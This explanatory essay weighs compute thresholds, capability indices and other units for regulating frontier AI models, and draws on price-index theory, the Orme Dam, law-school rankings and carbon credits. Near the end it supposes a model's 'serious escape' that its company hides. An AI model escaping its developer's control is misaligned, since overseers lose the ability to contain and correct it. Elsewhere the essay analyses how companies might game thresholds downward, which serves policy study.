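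According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without training a model on more than 10^26 operations, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its own research. He adds that compute is still perhaps a company's most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. That is an argument for counting a company's total compute, as Dean and Larsen propose, instead of the compute used to train one model.

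McCandlish's "most" allows for exceptions. In comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must give the state a safety framework. But it doesn't have to publish the Act's transparency reports for its smaller models, however capable they are. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no obligations under the Act.

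backslashN's post calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, a copy would still take 10^26 operations. Those numbers are guesses, but the reply is sound, because evidence that some frontier models need little compute doesn't show that every dangerous ability does.

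Anthropic has an interest here, as it has wanted a threshold of 10^25 since June. The disclosure also has drawbacks for the company, because rivals learn something about its efficiency. McCandlish believes a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, since he thinks its training is more efficient. His example of the Hugging Face break-in is weaker. IT之家 reports that he blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the break-in outside regulation, but California's officials had pointed to the threshold for an incident.

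### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Before this disclosure, the usual worry was that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated the growth in training compute and projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). It also projected that each year would add more models than the last.

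These forecasts count models by training compute and don't predict how dangerous they will be. If leading developers keep putting their extra chips into experiments instead of larger final runs, fewer models than forecast will exceed 10^26. McCandlish's evidence suggests that the threshold could then miss some of the most capable models in the world, though a legislator might take the low count as a sign that it is suitably narrow.

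A compute threshold can also be too broad and too narrow at the same time. By 2028, it might cover dozens of models whose abilities have become common, while a more efficient developer's newest model stays below it.

### How the 2024 criticisms look now

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, lists the reasons, including cleaner data, better designs and improvements after pretraining. Cohere sells AI models, so it had a stake in the outcome, but later evidence has largely supported this part of the argument.

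Its main examples were less convincing. The summary cites Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforming Falcon, with 180 billion, but parameter count doesn't measure training compute. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the 6 × N × D formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3 therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it had only a twenty-second of the parameters. That is still a gain in efficiency, but a much smaller one than the parameter counts suggest.

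Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the case for regulating companies by their spending, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a compute threshold gives AI companies one more reason to economise on compute. Compute is a cost, so they already want to use less of it for a given result. An asset threshold for banks is different because banks generally want to grow, which offsets the temptation to stay below it.

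Ball predicted that if legislators kept raising such a threshold to match the frontier, it would cover only the largest companies while smaller ones reached the same abilities with less compute. If legislators left it unchanged, Ball expected it to eventually cover much of the industry.

McCandlish's disclosure supports Ball's view of the incentives. It also shows a third possibility that Ball didn't emphasise: a frontier company can fall below an unchanged threshold. Ordinary competition was enough to bring Anthropic below it. There is no sign that the company limited its compute to avoid regulation, and its request for a lower threshold suggests otherwise.

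### Repairing the threshold

The simplest reply from defenders of compute is to lower the threshold. President Biden's order introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. To keep covering the abilities that a model trained with that much compute would have had then, the threshold would now have to be about 1.2 × 10^25 if the compute needed for a given ability halves every 12 months, or 4 × 10^24 if it halves every eight months. Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 is close to the first figure. It would cover many more Claude models, and its company-size condition would exclude small startups.

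The lower threshold would also become outdated, however. With an eight-month halving time, it would need another tenfold cut after 27 months. California's Department of Technology could flag this, because it must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

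Counting compute used after pretraining is sensible, but it can't fix the 10^26 threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California already counts it. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figures also include post-training, so those Claude models stay below the threshold even when all their compute is counted.

Inference compute is harder to add to the total. A model that uses 2 × 10^15 operations per answer would reach 10^25 after 5 billion answers. At 100 million answers a day, that would take 50 days. The total would rise with the model's popularity even though the model had not become more capable. A law could instead count the operations used for a single answer, but the user often chooses that number after the developer has released the model.

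Another reply is to define the threshold relative to the largest model. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, and expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a small regulator. But officials would need to know the size of the largest run, and companies usually keep that secret. If the leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, as David Sacks said in November, the threshold today would be about 10^26. The Claude models that McCandlish described would fall below that too.

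OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using pretraining loss for a related purpose. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a measure of compute misses, but it still doesn't reliably track what a model can do. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

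Kaplan also worries that a company could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't pay for loss. Officials also can't easily compare loss across companies, since each company measures it on its own text.

### Finding the best models and finding the dangerous ones

These repairs conflict because a compute threshold, like a capability threshold, can aim to cover either the best models of the moment or every model above a fixed level of danger. To cover only the best models, regulators would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues recommend raising Europe's from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, as reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). To cover every dangerous model, regulators would have to lower the threshold, because the same ability takes less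 compute each year.

The gap between a threshold set relative to the largest training run and the compute needed for a given ability widens quickly. Suppose the largest run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for the ability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. An ability that first appears exactly at the threshold would, a year later, need only about an eleventh of the new threshold's compute. The rule would stop covering new models with that ability just as they became affordable.

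Compute can still help to find dangerous models if legislators leave a wide margin. Suppose an ability first appears at 10^26 operations. Legislators might set the threshold at 10^24, allowing a factor of ten for the most efficient developers and another ten for progress expected before the next revision. Such a rule would be easy to apply, and an ordinary training run would be unlikely to produce the ability below the threshold. But the rule would also cover many harmless models, so it could justify little more than a notice to officials and a short test. It would still miss DeepSeek's small student model unless the compute used to train the teacher model also counted.

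## Can many abilities be combined into one score?

A law based on capability, like one based on compute, needs a number to compare with its threshold. But a model has many abilities, and it may be excellent at programming and mediocre at biology. Economists have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. A country has millions of prices, but its rules on pensions and taxes refer to a single rate of inflation. Statisticians produce that rate using an index number, which summarises many changing quantities in one figure by giving each a weight.

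### Bread and phones

Suppose people buy only bread and phones, and that both prices and purchases change from one year to the next.

| | Price of a loaf | Loaves bought | Price of a phone | Phones bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $1 | 100 | $10 | 5 |
| Second year | $2 | 60 | $5 | 20 |

Bread has doubled in price and phones have halved. The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the first year's purchases at old and new prices. Those purchases cost $150 at the old prices and $225 at the new ones, so the index rises by 50%. The Paasche index does the same with the second year's purchases, which cost $260 at the old prices and $220 at the new ones, so that index falls by 15%.

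Both calculations are correct. They differ because people bought more phones once the price fell, so the second year's basket gives phones more weight. The Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of 1.5 × 0.846, or about 1.13, a rise of 13%. An ordinary average would give a rise of 17%, so anyone who prefers Fisher's formula needs a reason.

### Properties that cannot all hold

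One way to choose a formula is the test approach, in which economists list the properties a good index should have and check each formula against them. For example, the change an index shows from one year to another should cancel out the change it shows in the opposite direction. The Fisher index passes this test, but the Laspeyres index does not. The Laspeyres index shows a rise of 18% from the second year back to the first, so after a round trip to the original prices it would show a rise of 77%.

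The American economist Irving Fisher wanted one index number formula for every purpose, although the British economist Francis Edgeworth had argued that the formula should depend on the purpose. Fisher first defended his "ideal" formula at a meeting of the American Statistical Association in December 1920, according to *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s* (Cruz e Silva and Almeida, 2020).

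Later mathematical work supported Edgeworth. *Fisher's Tests Revisited* (Eichhorn, 1976) weakened Fisher's tests considerably and proved that they still conflict. No index can pass them all, but if any one test is dropped, some index can pass the rest. Eichhorn and Voeller's *Theory of the Price Index* treats the conflict at book length.

*An impossibility result* gives a version with only three properties. "Identity" means that the price index is 1 if no price has changed, whatever people buy. "Circularity" means that the index from the first year to the second, multiplied by the index from the second to the third, equals the index from the first to the third. "Product" means that the price index multiplied by a matching quantity index equals the change in total spending.

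An example with just bread and phones shows why no index has all three properties. If we add a year in which prices stay the same but people change what they buy, the index for that year is 1 by identity. By circularity, adding that year then doesn't change the overall result. An index with both properties therefore can't depend on quantities.

Suppose people buy 100 loaves and 5 phones in both years. Quantities don't change, so the quantity index must be 1, and by the product property the price index must equal the ratio of the second year's spending to the first's, which is 1.5. If they instead buy 60 loaves and 20 phones in both years, the price index must be 0.85. Prices are the same in both cases, so a price index that ignores quantities would have to equal both 1.5 and 0.85.

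Statisticians have to give up at least one property, and which one they can do without depends on the job. Circularity matters when linking many years together, and the product property matters when compiling national accounts. A similar problem arises when comparing many things at once. *An impossibility theorem* sets four minimum conditions for a method of comparing several countries and proves that no method meets all four. A regulator ranking 20 AI models faces much the same problem as an economist ranking 20 countries.

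### When the basket goes out of date

To keep the basket recent, statisticians can use chaining, which means comparing each year only with the year before and multiplying the results. Suppose that in a third year bread returns to $1 and phones to $10, but people have become used to phones and buy 80 loaves and 15 phones. The Fisher index is 1.127 for the first step and 1.075 for the second, so the chained index shows a 21% rise even though both prices are back where they started.

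Keeping an old basket has drawbacks too. In the 1990s just under a third of US federal spending rose automatically with the consumer price index, and the Senate Finance Committee asked a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin to check the index's accuracy. The commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated that the index would overstate the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

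Officials updated the basket only about once a decade. Between updates, people switched away from goods that had become expensive and moved to discount stores, and the index largely missed both changes. New products also entered the basket late. If a mobile phone costs $1,000 at launch and $200 when statisticians add it, the index never records the $800 fall.

Changes in quality are even harder to measure. Suppose a $550 phone with a better battery replaces a $500 one. If statisticians value the improvement at $80, the price of a comparable phone has fallen by 6%, but if they value it at $20, the price has risen by 6%. The commission thought that officials were giving too little credit for such improvements. An article in The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought officials were giving too much, by a similar margin.

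Small errors add up once a law depends on the index. If true inflation is 2% a year and the index shows 3.1%, a pension of $1,000 a month grows to $1,357 after ten years instead of $1,219. The commission cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a bias of 1.1 points a year would add about $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006, more than the cost of any federal programme except Social Security, health care and defence.

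The commission recommended a formula from the "superlative" family, which includes Fisher's. The statisticians made seven changes to their methods between the commission's report and June 1999, according to GAO's *Consumer Price Index* (2000).

Changing the method creates another problem. In the 1980s, officials improved how the index measured housing costs but did not revise the earlier figures, so the exaggerated increases of the 1970s stayed in the level of the index and in every pension based on it. The Boskin Commission reported that by 1996 this had added $271 billion to the national debt through Social Security alone, including interest.

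### Weights for abilities

A price index weights goods by how much people spend on them, but there is no comparable record of how much each of a model's abilities matters. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 40 in biology, while model B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, B leads by 62.5 to 60. If coding counts for 70% and biology for 30%, A leads by 68 to 61.5.

A law with a threshold of 62 would cover only B under equal weights, and only A under the 70/30 split. A overtakes B when the weight on coding passes about 56%, and legislators can't determine from the test results whether the weight should be above or below that point.

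The weights for a combined score could come from the economy, but even people who measure economic value disagree about how to set them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose subjects by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That is reasonable for investors, but a safety law would need weights based on danger, and somebody would have to decide how many points of hacking skill equal one point of skill with biological viruses. SB 53 already contains a similar exchange rate between casualties and property damage.

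The choice of tests matters as much as the weights. In September 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For version 4.3, the company kept the weights of its four categories but replaced one coding test with a harder edition and a banking test with one on office software. These tests made up only 15% of the index, but the two models were tied at 53 in the new version.

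Artificial Analysis had good reasons for changing its index. It wanted harder tasks and more tests with private questions that developers couldn't train on. It had also delayed earlier updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. The current version gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability 25% each. Even equal weights are a judgement about what matters, and biology has no category of its own.

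### Averaging relative scores

A regulator might try to avoid the problem of scale by dividing each score by a reference model's score. Computer engineers used to do this when comparing machines. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, showed that taking the ordinary average of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

When run times are averaged relative to a reference computer, the choice of reference can determine which computer looks faster. Suppose computer X runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 40, while computer Y takes 20 seconds for each. Relative to X, Y takes twice as long on the first program and half as long on the second. That averages to 1.25 times as long, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X takes half as long on the first and twice as long on the second, so the average is again 1.25 and X looks 25% slower.

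Fleming and Wallace recommend the geometric mean, which is 1 whichever machine is the baseline. This removes the contradiction but not the need to choose weights. Anyone who runs each program once will finish in 40 seconds on Y and 50 on X, so Y is better for them even though the geometric mean shows a tie. According to *Motivating the Jevons and Laspeyres indices*, a geometric mean with fixed weights is the only price index that has both circularity and the five basic properties economists expect, but these properties don't determine the weights.

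The same reversal can happen with AI models. Model A scores 80 and 40, and a model C might score 50 and 60. C averages 106% when measured against A, and A averages 113% when measured against C. A law that covered every model "at least 5% better than the reference model" would cover whichever one wasn't the reference. This matters for definitions of frontier AI that compare each model with those already in use.

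### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, estimates how informative each test is from the results instead of setting weights by hand. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which one can write as:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

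Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A test hardly separates models far above its difficulty, which all score close to 100%, or models far below it, which all score close to 0%.

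Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best fit every score it has. It doesn't decide beforehand which models are strong or which tests are hard, and it uses no information about a model's age, developer or training compute.

This is also how the index links old tests to new ones. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test, a later model scores 80% on that test and 20% on a new one, and the newest model scores 50% on the new test. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, each step takes about 14 points of capability. The newest model is therefore about 28 points ahead of the oldest, although they share no test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method and found that capability on this scale rose in a straight line over time. Google DeepMind funded the paper and its researchers helped write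 it, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, as Epoch's own product.

The method resembles chaining, and a bad link can distort the result. If developers trained the middle-aged model on questions like those in the old test, its 80% would exaggerate its ability, and the measured gap between old and new models would be wrong. A fixed set of AI tests can exaggerate progress because developers focus on what the tests measure, much as a fixed consumer basket exaggerates inflation because shoppers buy less of what has become expensive. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models optimize for tests more aggressively than other developers do.

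The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The table shows some of the scores Epoch has published for models released up to the summer of 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
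| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | None, by definition |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

A legal threshold of 160 would fall inside the intervals of the three highest models, so officials couldn't be confident that any of them was above it. An interval about six points wide is not a serious problem for tracking a trend, because the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

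Later in 2026 GPT-6 Astra took the lead. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Hong, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were at the top by November.

GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1 points in the table and 162 in Lee's article. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift even if nobody retests it. American officials left old errors in the price index rather than revise past figures. Epoch's practice of revising past scores is better statistics, but under a law with a threshold of 161.5, it could bring a company under regulation because of somebody else's test results. A regulator could fix each model's score on the day it classifies the model. Artificial Analysis already does something like this for one of its tests.

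### How far a single ability explains the results

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so a model that does better on one test should do better on all of them, apart from noise. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes several possible structures, ranging from a single ability that underlies every benchmark to a separate ability for each, in which case a model's result on one benchmark wouldn't help predict its result on another. The evidence is much closer to a single ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a share of 90% for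 19 models on five benchmarks. The usual figure for people taking intelligence tests is 40% to 60%.

Other analyses suggest that abilities are more separate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Another, of 29 models, found distinct factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with only moderate correlations between them. Even in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had almost no correlation (0.04) with those on a hard test of general knowledge. HumanEval is old and strong models bunch near the top of it, which may partly explain the low correlation.

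Even when a general factor explains 75% of the variance in test scores, a single score leaves a lot unexplained about any one ability. Suppose scores on a biology test have a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 20, and the general factor explains 75% of their variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of 10 points, so a model with average general ability might easily score 60 or 40.

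The share is also likely to be smaller among the models regulators care about. These samples mix weak and strong models, and strong ones do better at nearly everything. If the spread in general ability is only a third as wide among leading models, while their individual strengths vary just as much, the general factor's share drops from 75% to 25%. Compute has the same weakness as a predictor near a threshold. The general factor's smaller share helps explain how GPT-6 Astra could lead Fable 5.1 overall but trail it in software engineering, by 164 to 167 on Epoch's separate scale for that field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics.

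The choice of benchmarks also limits the evidence. The five behind the 90% figure cover school and competition mathematics, programming, general knowledge and science questions. None tests whether a model can break into a network or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, so a strong general factor in those results can't show that an overall score would predict such abilities. Epoch uses extra tests for its separate cybersecurity index because its general index doesn't include them.

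### One index or a line for each danger

An index works best for comparisons over time, because harder tests can be added while keeping the same scale, whereas a single test is useful only until models master it. An index score is also harder to inflate. If 41 tests had equal weight, a developer that trained its model to score 20 points higher on one of them would raise the average by only about half a point. Because general ability helps with most tasks, a high score also gives some warning of dangers nobody has yet thought to test for. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has used an index of this kind, combining public and internal tests, in the safety-framework evaluations of its Claude Mythos Preview model.

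If a law used the score, though, developers may want low scores, and an index is easier to game downwards. A company could remove a model's knowledge of history, law and medicine, which would lower its score without making it any worse at hacking. It could also choose which results to publish, because Epoch can calculate a score from as few as four tests. Epoch limits this by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but a law would have to name the tests.

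A more basic objection is that averaging lets weakness in one field offset strength in another. A model that scores 95 in biology and 20 in coding averages 57.5, less than either A or B. If the biology score means that it can guide an amateur through making a virus, its poor coding does not reduce that danger. Separate thresholds avoid this problem. If they were set at 75 for coding and 60 for biology, the law would cover A for its coding, and both B and the biology specialist for their biology. Each developer would have to add the safeguards that fit its model.

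An overall score can hide a significant gain in one ability, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. The model was only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index and level with a competitor on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. But OpenAI found a significant jump in its cyber capabilities and judged that it met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

Setting a separate line for each ability still involves weights, because putting the coding line at 75 and the biology line at 60 is a judgement about how the two dangers compare. But officials can make that judgement by asking what a model at each level could help someone do, which is easier to answer than how many points of coding offset a point of biology. False alarms are a bigger drawback. If a law has ten lines and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, about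 40% of harmless models will cross at least one. Officials also have to pay for ten sets of tests, and any danger without a line goes unmeasured.

Separate thresholds for each ability therefore suit duties that respond to a particular danger, such as blocking help with cyberattacks, guarding a model's parameters, or getting approval before release under a law like MONITOR. An index is better for comparing models, for example to decide whether one trails the leaders far enough to qualify for an exemption under EU law. Officials could also use an index to choose which small models to test fully, or to notice that better algorithms have made a compute threshold outdated. In each case a wrong score leads to an unnecessary test or a missed one, and a sensible margin makes missed tests rarer.

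An index is also the obvious unit for a limit on capability growth like the one in the SAFE AI draft. Suppose officials allowed 7 points a year, half the recent rate. If each model's score were uncertain by about 3 points and the errors were independent, the measured gap between this year's best model and last year's would be uncertain by more than 4 points. Officials could therefore mistake a permitted gain of 7 points for a gain of 11, or the reverse. They would have to measure growth over several years or enforce the limit only against large violations.

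## What each unit lets officials see and others challenge

If measurement error put a company over a limit on capability growth, the company would want to know how officials had calculated its score and where it could appeal. Its chances of winning an appeal would depend partly on the unit. Whoever produces a number has an advantage in disputes over it, and people who can't see how it was calculated can do little to challenge it.

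*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as comparing different entities by a common metric, and treats it as a form of power. Whoever chooses the metric decides which facts the comparison includes. Suppose officials have long files on two AI models. One is a coding assistant that thousands of hospitals use, and the other is a biology model that anyone can download and modify. A compute threshold reduces the files to 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^24 operations. Officials can now rank these models along with 500 others, but the numbers don't show that hospitals depend on the first model or that strangers can alter the second.

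Some people refuse such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers call two values incommensurable if people can rank them but can't say by how much one exceeds the other. Others keep the word for values that people can't even rank. An official may be certain that helping someone make a pandemic virus is worse than helping with email fraud, without knowing whether it is a hundred times worse or a million. That official could write a rule for each danger but would struggle to choose the weights in an index. Outside philosophy, refusing to compare often expresses loyalty, as when a parent won't put any price on a child.

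### Why officials tie themselves to calculations

Experts usually prefer their own judgement, yet many adopt rigid numerical rules. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that they do so mainly under outside pressure. Porter told Florin in *The Greatest Number* that engineers and accountants would have made adjustments and exceptions if left alone. But sceptical outsiders criticised them, and they often lacked the credibility to depart from the rules.

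One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans harbours, canals and flood defences. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940 utility companies and railways began to attack the figures. The Corps then came into conflict over figures with the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams in the American West. When the agencies failed to negotiate common rules, they turned to economic theory to justify their methods. Porter (2007) stresses in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers developed cost-benefit analysis as a practical tool before economists became involved.

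Victorian actuaries had enough standing to resist the standard accounts that the British government tried to impose after scandals at insurance firms. They persuaded the government to rely on their skill and on private understandings instead, arguing that too much openness would alarm the public. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes Britain's mishandling of mad cow disease to the same closed style. In that case, the government failed to set up a database of affected herds.

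Porter (1996) writes in *Culture of Objectivity* that private judgement works best in close-knit groups, while explicit rules suit larger publics. A few dozen AI evaluators who know each other's work could probably agree on which models are dangerous without any formula. But a startup whose model they classified as dangerous would have no particular reason to trust them, and neither would a judge. A state agency with few AI experts would find it even harder to get its judgement accepted, which helps explain the appeal of a compute threshold like 10^26 operations.

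### The Orme Dam

For more than 40 years the Bureau of Reclamation planned a dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a mainly Yavapai community. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland, 1994) describes how the Bureau tried to include that loss in its calculations. Espeland had worked on the Bureau's study for a year as a social analyst.

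For the first 30 years, the Bureau's reports on the dam didn't mention the Yavapai. That changed because of the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, which requires federal agencies to compare the effects of their plans with those of the alternatives and to publish the results. In its first analysis of what the dam would do to the Yavapai, in 1976, the Bureau concluded that a people who had survived forced removals before would probably survive another. After an outcry, the Bureau withdrew the analysis and began a much larger study in 1978.

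In the new study, analysts priced the economic effects and used questions about trade-offs to turn public preferences into scores. They rated each social effect, multiplied the rating by a weight and added up the results. Moving the Yavapai, moving some non-Indian residents and reducing floods all went on the same scale.

In an invented example, removing the Yavapai has a rating of −9 and a weight of 5, while flood protection has a rating of +6 and a weight of 8. The total is −45 + 48, or +3, in favour of the dam. If an analyst who thinks the community deserves more raises the weight on removal to 6, the total falls to −6, against the dam. Many Yavapai believed that no amount of flood protection would be enough. "The land is our mother," one teenager said. "You don't sell your mother." An analyst can choose any weight under this scheme, but can't use it to record that view.

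The method also left out history, because a decision model compares the future consequences of each plan, and the past is the same under all of them. In 1875 the government had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles through winter mountains, despite promising that they could stay where they were forever. Many died. To the Yavapai, this history was central to what the dam would mean. Espeland argues that omitting it harmed them more than other groups, because without it, moving them looked much like moving anyone else.

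In September 1981 nearly 100 Yavapai walked 32 miles to the state capitol in Phoenix. They gave the governor a message handwritten on bark, which they hoped officials would find hard to file away. Espeland (2002), in *Lessons learned from a small native American community*, calls the government's decision not to build a proposed dam a great political victory for the reservation. McCool, reviewing Espeland's later book on the case, also gives some of the credit to the "number-crunching bureaucrats".

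The analysis distorted what the Yavapai stood to lose, but the law requiring it had forced the Bureau to consider them at all. The law also required the Bureau to publish its findings and respond to comments, which gave opponents a document they could attack in public and in court.

AI thresholds similarly leave out a company's history. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One hid a serious escape last year, and the other reported its own within a day. A compute threshold, a revenue threshold and a capability test would all treat them alike. Only a rule that counts incidents would distinguish between them, and it might penalise the company that reported its escape.

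### Law schools and their rankings

The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools with a score that combines reputation, students' admission test results, graduates' employment and other measures. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder, examines how the schools responded. Some moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates, which raised the employment figure. Many spent heavily on brochures for the academics at other schools who vote on reputation.

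Some schools also admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes, which for years the magazine left out of its test score measure. Suppose nine students have scores of 150, 152, 154 and so on up to 166, with a median of 158. If the school moves the two lowest scorers to its part-time programme, the median of the other seven is 160, so the school rises on the measure with the same nine students.

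Espeland and Sauder call this reactivity, meaning that people change what they do because someone is measuring it. Unlike the under-reporting by French firms with 50 employees, most of the law schools' figures were true. The schools had really changed, and the score had become a worse guide to what applicants wanted to know. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) discusses what this research might mean for people who have to deal with rankings.

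A capability threshold could affect AI companies in the same way even if nobody cheats. If the law tests for hacking and biology, a safety team will find it easier to get money for work on those two dangers than on a third that has no test. Rankings also make schools with different aims look like better and worse versions of the same thing. A law school that trains working adults for local practice looks like a weak imitation of Yale, much as a general index makes a specialised protein model look like a poor chatbot.

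### How much a tonne of gas is worth

Countries that want to trade cuts in different greenhouse gases need an exchange rate between them. They use global warming potential, which is the warming a gas causes over a set period divided by the warming from the same mass of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide therefore has a value of 1 by definition (Carbon Offset Guide, *Understanding Carbon Credits*). *Making things the same* (MacKenzie, 2009) studies how experts made the gases comparable and how this affected carbon markets.

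Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned credits for reducing emissions and sold them to governments and companies in developed countries. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, calls it the first global attempt to solve a problem like emissions through a market. One credit stood for a tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas. A tonne of HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that destroyed one tonne of it earned 11,700 credits, according to a textbook published by Macmillan.

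At an illustrative $10 a credit, destroying a tonne of the waste gas earns $117,000. If a factory produces three tonnes of the gas for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, and sells the refrigerant for $1,500 a tonne, it makes $150,000 from the refrigerant and $351,000 from destroying the gas. At those prices, the factory would profit from making refrigerant even if nobody bought it. Ecosystem Marketplace's *VCS Says Regulation Beats Trading For This Dangerous Greenhouse Gas* reports that 19 refrigerant plants, most of them in China, had registered to sell credits, and that many were overproducing the gas to be paid for destroying it. The European Union's carbon market stopped accepting these credits in May 2013.

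The estimate behind the exchange rate also changed. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific body that estimates these values, put HFC-23 at 14,800 over 100 years, according to Washington Monthly. At that rate, a factory would have earned 26% more credits for destroying each tonne. But the Kyoto Protocol applied revised values only to later commitment periods, so the old figure stayed in force until the end of 2012.

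The rate depends partly on a value judgement. Methane lasts only about a dozen years in the atmosphere, so the 2007 report gave it a value of 72 over 20 years and 25 over 100. Physicists can calculate both figures, but they can't determine whether governments should care more about the next 20 years or the next 100.

The case for a common unit is still strong. Economists tend to favour making emissions costly, as MacKenzie explains in *The Political Economy of Carbon Trading* (London Review of Books), and a price needs a unit. Without an exchange rate between gases, a country couldn't pay for the cheapest cuts first across all of them. MacKenzie concludes that the design of such markets deserves political attention in its own right, including technical details that usually get little notice.

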